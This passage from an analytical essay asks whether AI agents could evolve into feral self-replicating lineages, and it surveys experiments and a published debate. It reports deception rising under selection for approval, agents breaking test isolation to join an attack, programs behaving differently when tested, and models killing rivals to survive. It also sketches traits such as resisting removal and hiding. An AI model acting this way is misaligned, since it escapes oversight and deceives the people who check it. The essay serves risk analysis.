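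The audiences were themselves language models, so real customers might punish lies more often. The percentage rise also gives little indication of how common the lies were to begin with. Still, the experiment shows how breeders can get a trait they did not ask for, since the researchers rewarded approval and got more deception as well. Boudry compares models that users select for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive for profit, and so would probably not call this Darwinian. But the comparison fits less well here because the extra disinformation was an unintended side effect.

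An experiment on selection without any training had a similar result. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) ran groups of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents about the payment rule or how they were doing.

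In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. Agents there used about 309 tokens a round at first, and at that rate an agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average use fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell to 10%. The surviving instructions contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy.

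Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change but suggests that the rewriting itself may have favoured careful work. Selection in the token market had to overcome any such tendency, which makes the collapse there more striking. In eight of the ten runs of that market, the whole final population descended from one founding agent.

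The researchers set the payment rules and ran the copying, so these agents count as domesticated. The outcome depended on what the breeders checked. The agents became accurate where wrong answers were penalised, as Boudry and Friederich would predict, but where they weren't, the market filled with cheap agents that did the job badly. Darwin called something close to this "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like without planning the result. Boudry and Friederich discuss it as a step between deliberate breeding and wild selection, and much of the market for AI agents seems to belong there.

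### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Boudry's short commentary on the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, together with their reply. Boudry then answered the reply in *What Does AI Want?*, an essay on his own site. The two sides disagree on five points.

According to the reply, people testing a complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour. Boudry accepts this and says the same was true of all breeding until recently. For thousands of years farmers selected plants and animals without knowing what a gene was, and it mostly worked. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich admit that it sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But farmers had some advantages over AI developers. A potato is as poisonous during a test as afterwards, whereas an AI may behave differently when tested.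 A bad variety also stayed in the fields where people planted it, while a flaw in a model exists in every copy.

Faster improvement doesn't help if the breeder measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show this with a mathematical model of a lineage whose members choose between two actions. One action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and members that choose wrongly leave no offspring. The lineage grows fastest if a fraction p of its members choose the first action. If a fraction f choose it, the growth lost in each generation is

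R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.8 and the lineage starts at f = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.19. Agents that produce many variants of themselves and keep the best can reduce the loss quickly. But if their test treats 0.6 as the ideal, they settle near 0.6, where the loss is still 0.09, or about 9% less growth per generation. Producing more variants only gets them there sooner, and their test scores keep improving as they approach it. In the model, natural selection on actual results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. This is not reassuring for feral copies, because selection would push them towards faster growth and people would have no say in it.

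Müller and colleagues also argue that usefulness trades off against control. The essay doesn't address this directly, but Boudry had earlier pointed out that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. A chess program can only choose moves, however, whereas an agent's usefulness depends partly on what its owner lets it do. Suppose Pilcrow asks Ana to approve each of the 100 messages it sends a day. If each approval takes 30 seconds, she spends 50 minutes a day on them. A version that doesn't ask saves her that time, and unless something goes wrong she will probably keep and copy it. She would be breeding out a safeguard to save time, even if the agent had no desire to escape her control.

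The dispute about deception is partly about what the word means. Boudry says deception in biology means sending false signals that help the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing patterns, he says, deceives in this sense without knowing it. Whether a language model gets copied doesn't depend on whether its lies succeed, so he sees only the appearance of deception, produced by a system that imitates human writing. He also says models have no goals in the sense that animals do and will sit idle until someone prompts them. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it came from evolution or from training, and that the systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including copying themselves. A person who sends money to a deceptive agent loses it either way. A model on its own does sit idle, but an agent's scaffold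 can keep feeding the model its own output for as long as someone pays for the server.

Unwanted behaviour can appear without selection among free copies. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill, about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Their behaviour had not evolved through survival in the wild.

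This supports Boudry's view that present misconduct comes from training, but it makes that view less reassuring than he thinks. He argues that misconduct lowers an AI's fitness because companies retrain the model and the next release behaves better. But anyone who prefers the old version of an open-weight model can keep running it.

The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spent hundreds of millions of years evolving in wild hosts, while AI has always been under human control. According to the reply, he misread the comparison, which meant that before the pandemic people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have restricted them by regulation. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic, and a ban on markets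 selling exotic animals would only have reduced the risk. Read this way, the comparison bears on whether rules made in advance can work, not on how far AI has evolved. One route to feral AI is easy to foresee, in which someone gives an agent money and permission to start copies of itself.

A disagreement about precaution underlies this debate. Müller and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that, because society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution has often done harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots,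 when the disease itself caused far more of them. These cases count against the worst-case rule more than against the declaration, which asks for cost-effective measures. Boudry allows that risks of irreversible catastrophe might deserve special treatment, but he thinks speculation about superintelligence also calls for the knowledge of psychologists and biologists. This is an odd objection to the paper, since two of its three authors are biologists.

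### Many breeders who want different things

Open weights are the hardest case for Boudry's position because they let anyone become a breeder. He says that having many breeders has always been normal. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and breeds without any central plan. He also argues that varied breeders make it less likely that all AI will end up as one type, selfish or otherwise, just as dogs became both sheepdogs and lapdogs.

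That is a reasonable claim about the average model, but feral AI could start from a single unusual one. Suppose each modified model has a one in 10,000 chance that its maker, on purpose or by accident, sets it up to run and copy itself without supervision. Among Qwen's more than 170,000 derivatives, we would expect about 17 such cases. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and most such attempts might fail for lack of money. But more breeders means more attempts, and the variety that Boudry finds reassuring also means that some breeders will want things that nobody else does.

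The models people choose to copy are some evidence of what they want, and there is demand for models that refuse less. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025) counted more than 8,600 repositories of models altered to remove safety behaviour. The most popular 5% of their publishers received over 60% of the downloads. In tests, unaltered models complied with about a fifth of harmful requests, and altered ones with about four-fifths. The altered models are a small share of those on Hugging Face, and download counts don't show how many people run what they download, or why.

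Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers all press for AI that is obedient, helpful and cooperative. The demand for models that never refuse shows that some consumers press against the caution that companies build in, and with open weights they can get what they want without asking the company. But a model that never refuses is more obedient to its user. People who download one are selecting for an AI that does what they say, which is very different from selecting for one that resists being switched off. The evidence therefore supports Boudry's view that people are still doing the breeding, but undermines his expectation that the breeding will make AI safer.

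Fine-tuned models also form family trees that researchers can trace on Hugging Face, so users select among lineages as well as single models. A company can correct a fault in its next release, but it can't control which branch other people build on.

### Agreement about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems competed for survival over many generations without human supervision, they would probably come to resist being switched off, and that this could be a grave danger to human societies. The two philosophers can't rule out that someone will set up such a competition deliberately or that AI will escape through human error. Boudry now thinks it plausible that AI systems will go feral at some point. He supports the ban that Müller and colleagues propose on releasing self-replicating agents.

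He still doesn't expect a catastrophe. He thinks an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software is more likely, with docile AI helping to hunt feral AI, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits one exception, that human hunters drove several large animal species to extinction, but says feral AI would face capable domesticated AI instead of large, dumb animals.

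Boudry and Friederich also suggest that very intelligent AI might escape blind selection by planning its own evolution. Planning would make an agent's successors better, but selection would still determine which of them lasted. If a hundred feral copies each planned their successors carefully and hosts removed most of those successors, the remaining ones would come from the copies whose plans were best at avoiding removal.

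Domestication would probably still affect the first feral copies. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feralization in animals and plants, reports that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet some have returned to it. A feral Pilcrow would likewise start out with habits that suited Ana, such as correcting product descriptions politely, and some of those habits might help it earn money. Boudry expects a drive for self-preservation to take much longer to appear. He wrote of thousands of generations of blind selection in his first essay and millions of rounds in his second. The earlier example of variants going from 10% to 81% of a population in twenty rounds doesn't contradict him, because some copies already had the trait that spread. Building a new drive out of many small changes would take a continuing supply of new differences that successors inherit.

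## Whether copies vary and pass their differences on

Boudry's thousands of generations would need a steady supply of new inherited differences, which copying a weight file doesn't provide. Computers check files for errors as they store and send them, so the copy on a new server normally matches the original exactly. Ten thousand copies of Pilcrow's base model have the same weights. Some copies will outlast others by luck, but selection can't act on weights that are identical.

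Differences between copies would have to come from further training or from parts of the agent other than its weights. In biology, replicators that make copying errors also tend to evolve towards making fewer, which would reduce variation.

### Mutation load

Most mutations that have any effect do harm, so a lineage that mutates keeps losing some of its offspring. Geneticists call this cost the mutation load. If each offspring receives U new harmful mutations on average, and these occur independently, the share of offspring that receive none is

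e^(−U)

Suppose that any harmful mutation stops an offspring from reproducing. If offspring have an average of 0.1 harmful mutations each (U = 0.1), about 90.5% of them have none. A rival lineage that copies itself exactly loses no offspring to mutation, so it outgrows the mutating lineage by about 10.5% a generation. Starting from 1% of the population, the exact copiers would make up 60% of it after fifty generations, even though they can never improve.

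Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied mutation rates in a virtual world of self-copying programs. They first fixed the rate at fifteen different values for about 15,000 generations, and populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation adapted best. When they let the rate evolve, it settled far below that value, even in populations that started above it. They also had organisms with the 4.6 rate compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutators won all 50 contests, each in under 40 generations.

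Harmful mutations set the lineage back in every generation, while a useful mutation may take a long time to appear. In simpler worlds, where each small change could bring an improvement, the mutation rate instead evolved to nearly its best value. It fell too low only when an improvement needed several changes that were each harmful on their own, and it fell further as the number of such changes grew. So the argument applies most strongly to things like program code, where a partial change usually breaks something, and less strongly to plain-language instructions, where a partial change may have little effect.

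Organisms never reach a mutation rate of zero. One reason, according to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, is that cells spend energy and time on proofreading and repairing their DNA. Another is the "drift barrier", which *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* traces to the geneticist Michael Lynch. In a small population, chance can outweigh the slight disadvantage of a few extra mutations, so selection can't lower the rate further. Rates can also change quickly in either direction. In the laboratory experiments of *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, they fell even in cells that had lost one of their systems for repairing DNA.

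Copying software accurately takes no comparable effort. An exact copy of a file is the easiest kind to make, and anyone who wants errors has to write a program that makes them.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested whether language models can reproduce with inherited differences. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), he distinguishes five ways they might do so.

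| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Source of differences | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | The text of a program | Errors in writing out the text | Training a tiny model | Evolves, and copies itself better |
| Mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes to them | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
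| Teaching | The program text and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days on one graphics card | Text copied almost exactly, knowledge only in part |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

In the retraining method, the genome is a short Python program. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the genome, which builds a tiny model and trains it to reproduce the genome's own text. The box then gives the model a fixed prompt, and the model's output becomes the next genome. The model picks each character at random according to its learned probabilities, so it occasionally picks a wrong one, which becomes a mutation.

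Hintze had Claude Opus 5.5 write the founding genome, which is 1,791 characters long. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the altered ones failed. One, for example, saved its trained model under a garbled name that the box didn't look for. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which Python copies but doesn't execute. A mutation in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring and to all 20 offspring of one of those, so harmless differences do pass on.

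Hintze also asked other models to write such a genome. Five leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3.8 27B, the model in Pilcrow, failed in a single conversation of up to five rounds, and none of the eighteen models that he ran on local machines succeeded.

#### The population that learned to copy itself

To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze built one that copied itself poorly, leaving it room to improve. It had about 27,000 parameters, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its training settings came from 48 short comment lines, so a mutation there could change the settings a little without breaking the program.

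Each generation had 100 of these organisms. Each organism could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, some for its own training and one trillion for every offspring. The founder's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. It did not select organisms in any other way, so an organism succeeded by copying itself accurately or with fewer operations.

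Between the first and third generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations caused the rise, and all 88 working organisms in the last generation carried both. Each mutation deleted a line break between two of the comment lines, which disabled both lines. One mutation made the model wider, and the other raised its learning rate.

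Hintze's replicators met all three of Lewontin's conditions with no outside program deciding what to mutate, although they were a single population whose founder had an obvious fault that small changes could repair. The mutation rate also fell, from about 94% of offspring differing from their parent at the start to 8% by the end, so the population improved by losing most of its own variation.

The outcome depends heavily on the rule for choosing parents. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how few resources they used in training, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that had destroyed its settings and barely trained took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

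#### What a lineage keeps

Hintze then followed three single lineages whose genomes carried extra content. One carried an abridged short story that was not under selection. After 300 steps the story had lost its title and two long passages, and its meaning had moved away from the original. Another carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, which were also not under selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated, though the model still answered 84 of the questions about the facts.

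The third lineage carried a controller for a simple game where an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Here selection acted on the score. The controller is a line of 64 letters, and a routine in the genome changed about four of them in each offspring and left the rest of the program alone. The controller played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics card. It adapted about as fast as the same search without a language model. Meanwhile, parts of the program outside the controller decayed, including the routine that made the changes, which could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

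An agent like Pilcrow is organised more like this lineage than like the founding genome, because its instructions and memory can change without damaging the program that starts new copies. Mutations in the instructions and memory carry much less load, since few of them stop the agent from reproducing. Refusing harmful requests would be in the same position as the story and the facts, unless refusals affected how long copies lasted or how much they earned.

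#### Mutating the weights directly

A model could also pass on its weights with small random changes, without any training. Hintze gave tiny models of 10,761 weights the ability to do this. Each one wrote a program that loaded its parent's weights, made random changes and saved the result. The same text also contained a controller for the block game. He ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average.

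The founder handled half of the game's 80 trials correctly. At every mutation rate, the surviving models averaged only 57% to 60%, and no population came near a perfect score. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Another 12 stopped mutating. In all 12, nearly every working model wrote the same two wrong characters into the line of code that changes the weights, so Python ignored the rest of the line as a comment. Because mutation no longer damaged their children, these models took over.

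Hintze tried to prevent this by giving no offspring to any model identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that trial died out.

Tiny models that do almost nothing except write out one program are a harsh test of tolerance to random changes, because nearly any change to the output breaks the program. Large trained models seem to tolerate random changes far better. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many small random changes to a large trained model's weights improve it on some task, often while making it worse on others, whereas such improvements are extremely rare around untrained weights. Selection would then have variants specialized for different tasks to act on.

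There is a catch in how people usually exploit random changes. In a method called evolution strategies, a program makes many randomly altered versions of a model, scores each on a task, and moves the original in a weighted average of their directions:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ R_i ε_i

θ is the original list of weights, ε_i is the random change in version i, R_i is that version's score relative to the average, N is the number of versions and α sets the size of the step. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used this to fine-tune every weight of models with billions of parameters, and it did better than standard reinforcement learning. But Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that every altered version can score worse than the original while the combined step still improves it. Natural selection among separate copies has no such averaging. If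 all the altered copies are worse, the unaltered parent wins, much as the non-mutators did in Hintze's populations. A lineage would need some program that collected the scores of many relatives and combined their changes, which is closer to a training run than to evolution in the wild.

#### Teaching a child

Hintze's last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is one of the smallest available. Repeating its original training on about 36 trillion tokens would take around 10^23 arithmetic operations, more than a hobbyist or small laboratory could manage. Hintze instead used the model as a parent that generated a large body of text. A child model with random initial weights then trained on that text to match the parent's predictions for each next token. The child also trained occasionally on the genome, the program that runs the whole process.

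After two billion tokens of teaching, 13 of the 16 genomes the child wrote were usable and 11 were exact. The child had learned much less of everything else.

| Measure | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts passed at easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts passed at medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts passed at hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

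On seven standard benchmarks, the child recovered about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. It kept more of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as studies of models trained on other models' output suggest, but he measured only the first generation. One child's genome trained a grandchild on much less text, and the grandchild had no working offspring.

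Making this one weak child took about three days on a consumer graphics card, or two days on a data-centre chip that would cost $100 to $200 to rent. Hintze estimates that a child taught with ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days. Making a hundred children of that quality on a single consumer card would take roughly four and a half years. Curves fitted to the results suggest that even a child taught with 100 billion tokens would not match its parent.

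These costs rule out evolution by teaching for now, but they matter little for open-weight agents. A model needs to teach its child only if it can't access its own weights. Anyone running an open model already has the weights, and so does an agent with permission to read the folder that holds them.

### The combination nobody tested

In the method that matters most for open-weight agents, the last in Hintze's table, a copy inherits its parent's exact weights and a body of training text, or corpus, and then fine-tunes on that corpus. Hintze discusses this method but didn't test it, and to his knowledge nobody else has tested it in full. Other researchers have built models that write their own fine-tuning data, and populations of adapters that evolve on a fixed base model, but none of these systems combines inheriting, altering and selecting a corpus.

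The method would avoid the main problems with the other four. The child starts as an exact copy, so it keeps everything the parent knew, and the corpus adds differences that a plain file copy lacks. The method also looks affordable. Ana trained adapters for Pilcrow on her own corrections, and a feral copy could do the same with its own jobs if it could rent a suitable machine for long enough.

Suppose a copy of Pilcrow inherits a corpus of 2,000 corrected product descriptions. It replaces 100 of them with descriptions that customers paid for promptly, trains a new adapter, and passes the new corpus and adapter to its successor. Changing 5% of the corpus will probably shift the agent's behaviour slightly and is unlikely to stop it from running. Selection works well on small, survivable changes like this, but an experiment would have to measure how much the change would alter the adapter and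 whether the effect would last through ten rounds of retraining.

Hintze's other results suggest two ways it could fail. A lineage might stop retraining, because a copy that skips it saves money and risks no damage. Or the traits that selection ignores might decay. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives some evidence of such decay in models that trained on data they had generated themselves. Their safety behaviour weakened even when the data contained nothing openly harmful, and extra safety training afterwards didn't fully restore it. If the same happened over successive generations of copies, caution would fade even without selection against it.

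Hintze calls this untested method "Lamarckian self-modification", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and doesn't count it as strictly Darwinian evolution. The label makes little difference to which agents will be around later, because Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents but don't specify how the resemblance arises.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

People already copy and fine-tune open models on a huge scale, and they leave records of which model came from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A typical tree starts with a company's base model. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen direct children were fine-tuned versions and the other thirteen were compressed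 versions. Only two had descendants of their own. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers compared each model's metadata, the short record of its licence, languages, task and other labels. They scored two records as similar if they shared terms, and gave more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and close relatives resembled each other more than distant ones. But sibling models were more alike than parent and child, which is the reverse of what random mutation would produce.

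Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child shares eight traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share six or seven with each other. If every child instead makes the same two changes, siblings share all ten traits with each other and still eight with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes on Hugging Face are frequent and mostly go in consistent directions.

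| Trait | How it changed from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Different in 15% of cases, usually more permissive |
| Task | Different in 23% of cases, mostly in a consistent order |
| Languages | Fewer, with a strong drift towards English only |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often generated automatically |

Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from how Hugging Face keeps its records. A fine-tuned model's metadata can carry a tag naming its parent, which siblings would share and the parent would lack. Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern in the models' written documentation, but training software often fills that in with standard text. The study didn't compare the models' weights. It therefore shows that related models have similar labels, but is much weaker evidence that they behave alike.

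It also doesn't measure selection. When a model has a more permissive licence than its parent, that change belongs to the second term of Price's equation, the average change in a trait as it is passed on. Selection is the first term, which depends on whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure may explain several of the trends, but habit or convenience could too. For example, someone who uploads a fine-tuned model may choose the licence they always use.

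The study is evidence that open models vary as people copy and modify them. Its licence comparison alone covered about 320,000 recorded steps from parent model to child model, and nearly all the changes were deliberate or built into people's tools. Such changes could also produce variation among feral lineages. A copy that went feral would start with whatever its last human owner had trained into it, so copies from different owners would differ from the beginning.

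### Inheritance outside the weights

An agent can also pass on a great deal without any change to its weights, because a successor that receives the whole folder gets the scaffold too.

Selection can act on agents that differ only in their instructions, as it did in the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues. A research program did the copying there, but an agent that starts its own successors could pass on a page of text just as easily.

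An agent also adds to its memory simply by working, and if it saves a note and then copies its folder, the copy inherits the note. Lamarck thought that animals pass on changes they acquire during their lives in a similar way, so that a giraffe's stretching would lengthen its offspring's neck. Bodies mostly don't work like that, because a change to the neck doesn't rewrite the DNA in sperm or eggs.

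*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, points out that agents pass on such memories undiluted. A human ancestor five generations back contributes about 1/32 of a person's genes on average, while a memory file copied in full five times still holds every line. That includes private details about the parent's customers and any false memories an attacker planted.

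This kind of inheritance also gets around a limit on selection alone. In the model by Lo and Zhao, a purely Darwinian population can never adapt to a change in its surroundings if no member already has the right behaviour, because the model leaves out mutation. A lineage that learns and passes on its learning still adapts. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour f and the best behaviour p:

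f_next = f + λ(p − f)

The fraction λ depends on how much a copy learns and how much of that reaches its successors. If p is 0.8, f starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the lineage reaches 0.56 after one generation and 0.77 after ten. The model assumes that learning moves in the right direction, which is optimistic for an agent that can judge only by its own notes. Inherited learning also affects how fast a population changes.

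Inherited learning can also mislead the next generation. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) compared the two kinds of inheritance in simulated agents. Which did better depended on whether different environments called for conflicting behaviour and whether the agents could anticipate the change. In one test world the goal switched direction every generation, so a child that inherited its parent's habit of heading left started at a disadvantage unless it could tell where the goal was. Feral copies would face a similar problem if their notes recorded which hosts ignore complaints, because hosts change their policies.

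Memory can also drift through an agent's successes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store highly rated jobs and look up similar ones when a new job arrives. If customers rated Pilcrow highly whenever it promised a refund, it would keep finding those jobs and might start promising refunds to everyone. A successor would begin with the same examples in its memory.

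For selection, how long a difference lasts matters as much as how easily it arises. Suppose copies with a useful note leave σ times as many successors as the others, and a fraction r of those successors keep the note. The note can spread from a few copies only if

σr > 1

If a note in an agent's memory gives the agent 20% more successors, the note spreads only if more than 83% of those successors keep it. If 90% keep it, the note spreads to 40% of the population and stops there, because losses then balance gains. If 80% keep it, it disappears even though it helps. Agents often condense their memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a note has to survive every round of condensing before the next copy starts. A standing rule in the instructions should last much longer than an entry in a log of past jobs.

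Code changes are rarer but could last longest. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a system called OurArk that gives each agent its own copy of its software. A new agent receives its parent's code once, at birth. Later it can request recent changes from its parent's source and adopt the ones it wants, and it can also learn skills from agents outside its family. Changes are tested and reviewed first, which removes many of the kind of broken versions that killed Hintze's mutants. Because an agent's traits may come from several lineages, a useful piece of code can spread even if the agent that wrote it leaves no successors.

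Whether any of this happens depends on what the copying step includes. If Pilcrow's routine for adding capacity downloads the original model and Ana's original instructions, each successor starts without anything its parent learned. If the routine copies the running folder, the successor inherits everything in it, including the mistakes. A fresh start protects a lineage from accumulated bad notes, just as exact copying protects it from harmful mutations. Ana would have made this choice in one line of code, probably without thinking about evolution.

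## Which traits selection would reward among free-running copies

When a successor inherits its parent's whole folder, whatever helped the parent leave successors will tend to spread. Hendrycks expects this to favour taking resources and resisting removal, but a copy can succeed in other ways. Its reproduction number is its copying rate, b, multiplied by its average lifetime, L:

R = b × L

Pilcrow's quieter variant reached an R of 1.2 by lasting 60 days. A copy could last that long by blocking the host's attempts to delete it, by hiding, or by doing work that customers don't want to lose.

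| Trait | Copying rate | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Taking more | Rises, because the copy can afford more servers | Falls if victims notice |
| Resisting removal | Falls a little, because backups cost money | Rises, unless resistance provokes a wider hunt |
| Being useful | Rises with income | Rises, because customers and hosts want the copy to stay |
| Being cheap | Rises, because the same money runs more copies | Rises when money is short |
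| Going unnoticed | Falls if the copy has to hold back | Rises |

Which effects are largest depends on the environment. The evidence comes from programs evolved in artificial worlds, language models in simulated societies, and real parasites.

### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

Tom Ray began Tierra with one program of 80 instructions, in a memory with room for 60,000. The program measured its own length, claimed a free block of memory and copied itself there. Random changes produced variants. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs first, but programs that made errors moved up its queue and were deleted sooner.

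Tierra's parasites were only 45 instructions long and reproduced faster because they borrowed their neighbours' copying routine. They took nothing else from their hosts, but competed with them for memory. Parasites couldn't multiply without hosts, so their numbers fell when hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved to resist parasites and to capture the processor time of any that tried to use their code.

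In Tierra, Tom Ray's simulation of evolving computer programs, runs that favoured short programs produced one that could copy itself with only 22 instructions, in about a sixth of the time the original needed. At different times, selection favoured programs that exploited others, programs that resisted exploitation, and programs that needed little computation to copy themselves. No program evolved a way to escape the reaper, the routine that deleted programs when memory filled up, because Ray gave them no way to influence it beyond making fewer errors.

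Usefulness can also evolve if something rewards it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Richard Lenski and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments in Avida, the virtual world in which Clune and colleagues later studied mutation rates. Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations on numbers. The reward ranged from doubling a program's speed for the simplest operation to multiplying it by 32 for the hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match.

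The founding programs could perform none of the operations, yet 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest one. In one population that the researchers traced step by step, 111 mutations led to it, and 18 of them were harmful when they arose. When the researchers rewarded only the hardest operation, none of 50 populations evolved it, because it depended on simpler skills that also had to be rewarded.

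An elaborate way of avoiding detection might have to evolve through simpler versions that each help copies survive. Free-running copies could probably find such versions, because some hosting companies barely check their customers while others check thoroughly, so even a crude disguise would help somewhere. A language model might also skip steps by writing a complicated disguise in one go, which random mutation can't do.

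Programs can adapt to the tests used to screen them. In one case described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a researcher removed programs that copied themselves too fast in a test, and the population evolved to behave differently when tested. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a similar problem in AI. In the simulation, each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value, and repeated selection by the test can make deceptive beliefs universal in a population of models.

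Boudry accepts in Quillette that Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in living things. Results from Tierra, an artificial-life simulation, support this, but its shortest programs did well without attacking others. In Avida, another such simulation, programs gained processor time by doing sums.

### Language models that compete to survive

Ray's first program only copied itself, but an agent built on a language model starts with many habits from its training text. The first free-running copies might therefore already take from others or share with them before any selection.

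In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for such habits in eight models, using a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still. A food source gave 50 units, and producing an offspring took 150. Agents could give energy to others, or kill them and take theirs. The researchers told the models these rules, and that an agent without energy would die, but gave them no goal.

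When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a harsher test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. They then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
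|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so 83% would be five out of six. Killing the other agent gained the attacker at most 20 units, enough to stand still for another 20 steps before starving. Five of the eight models never attacked in this test. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both large models, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive.

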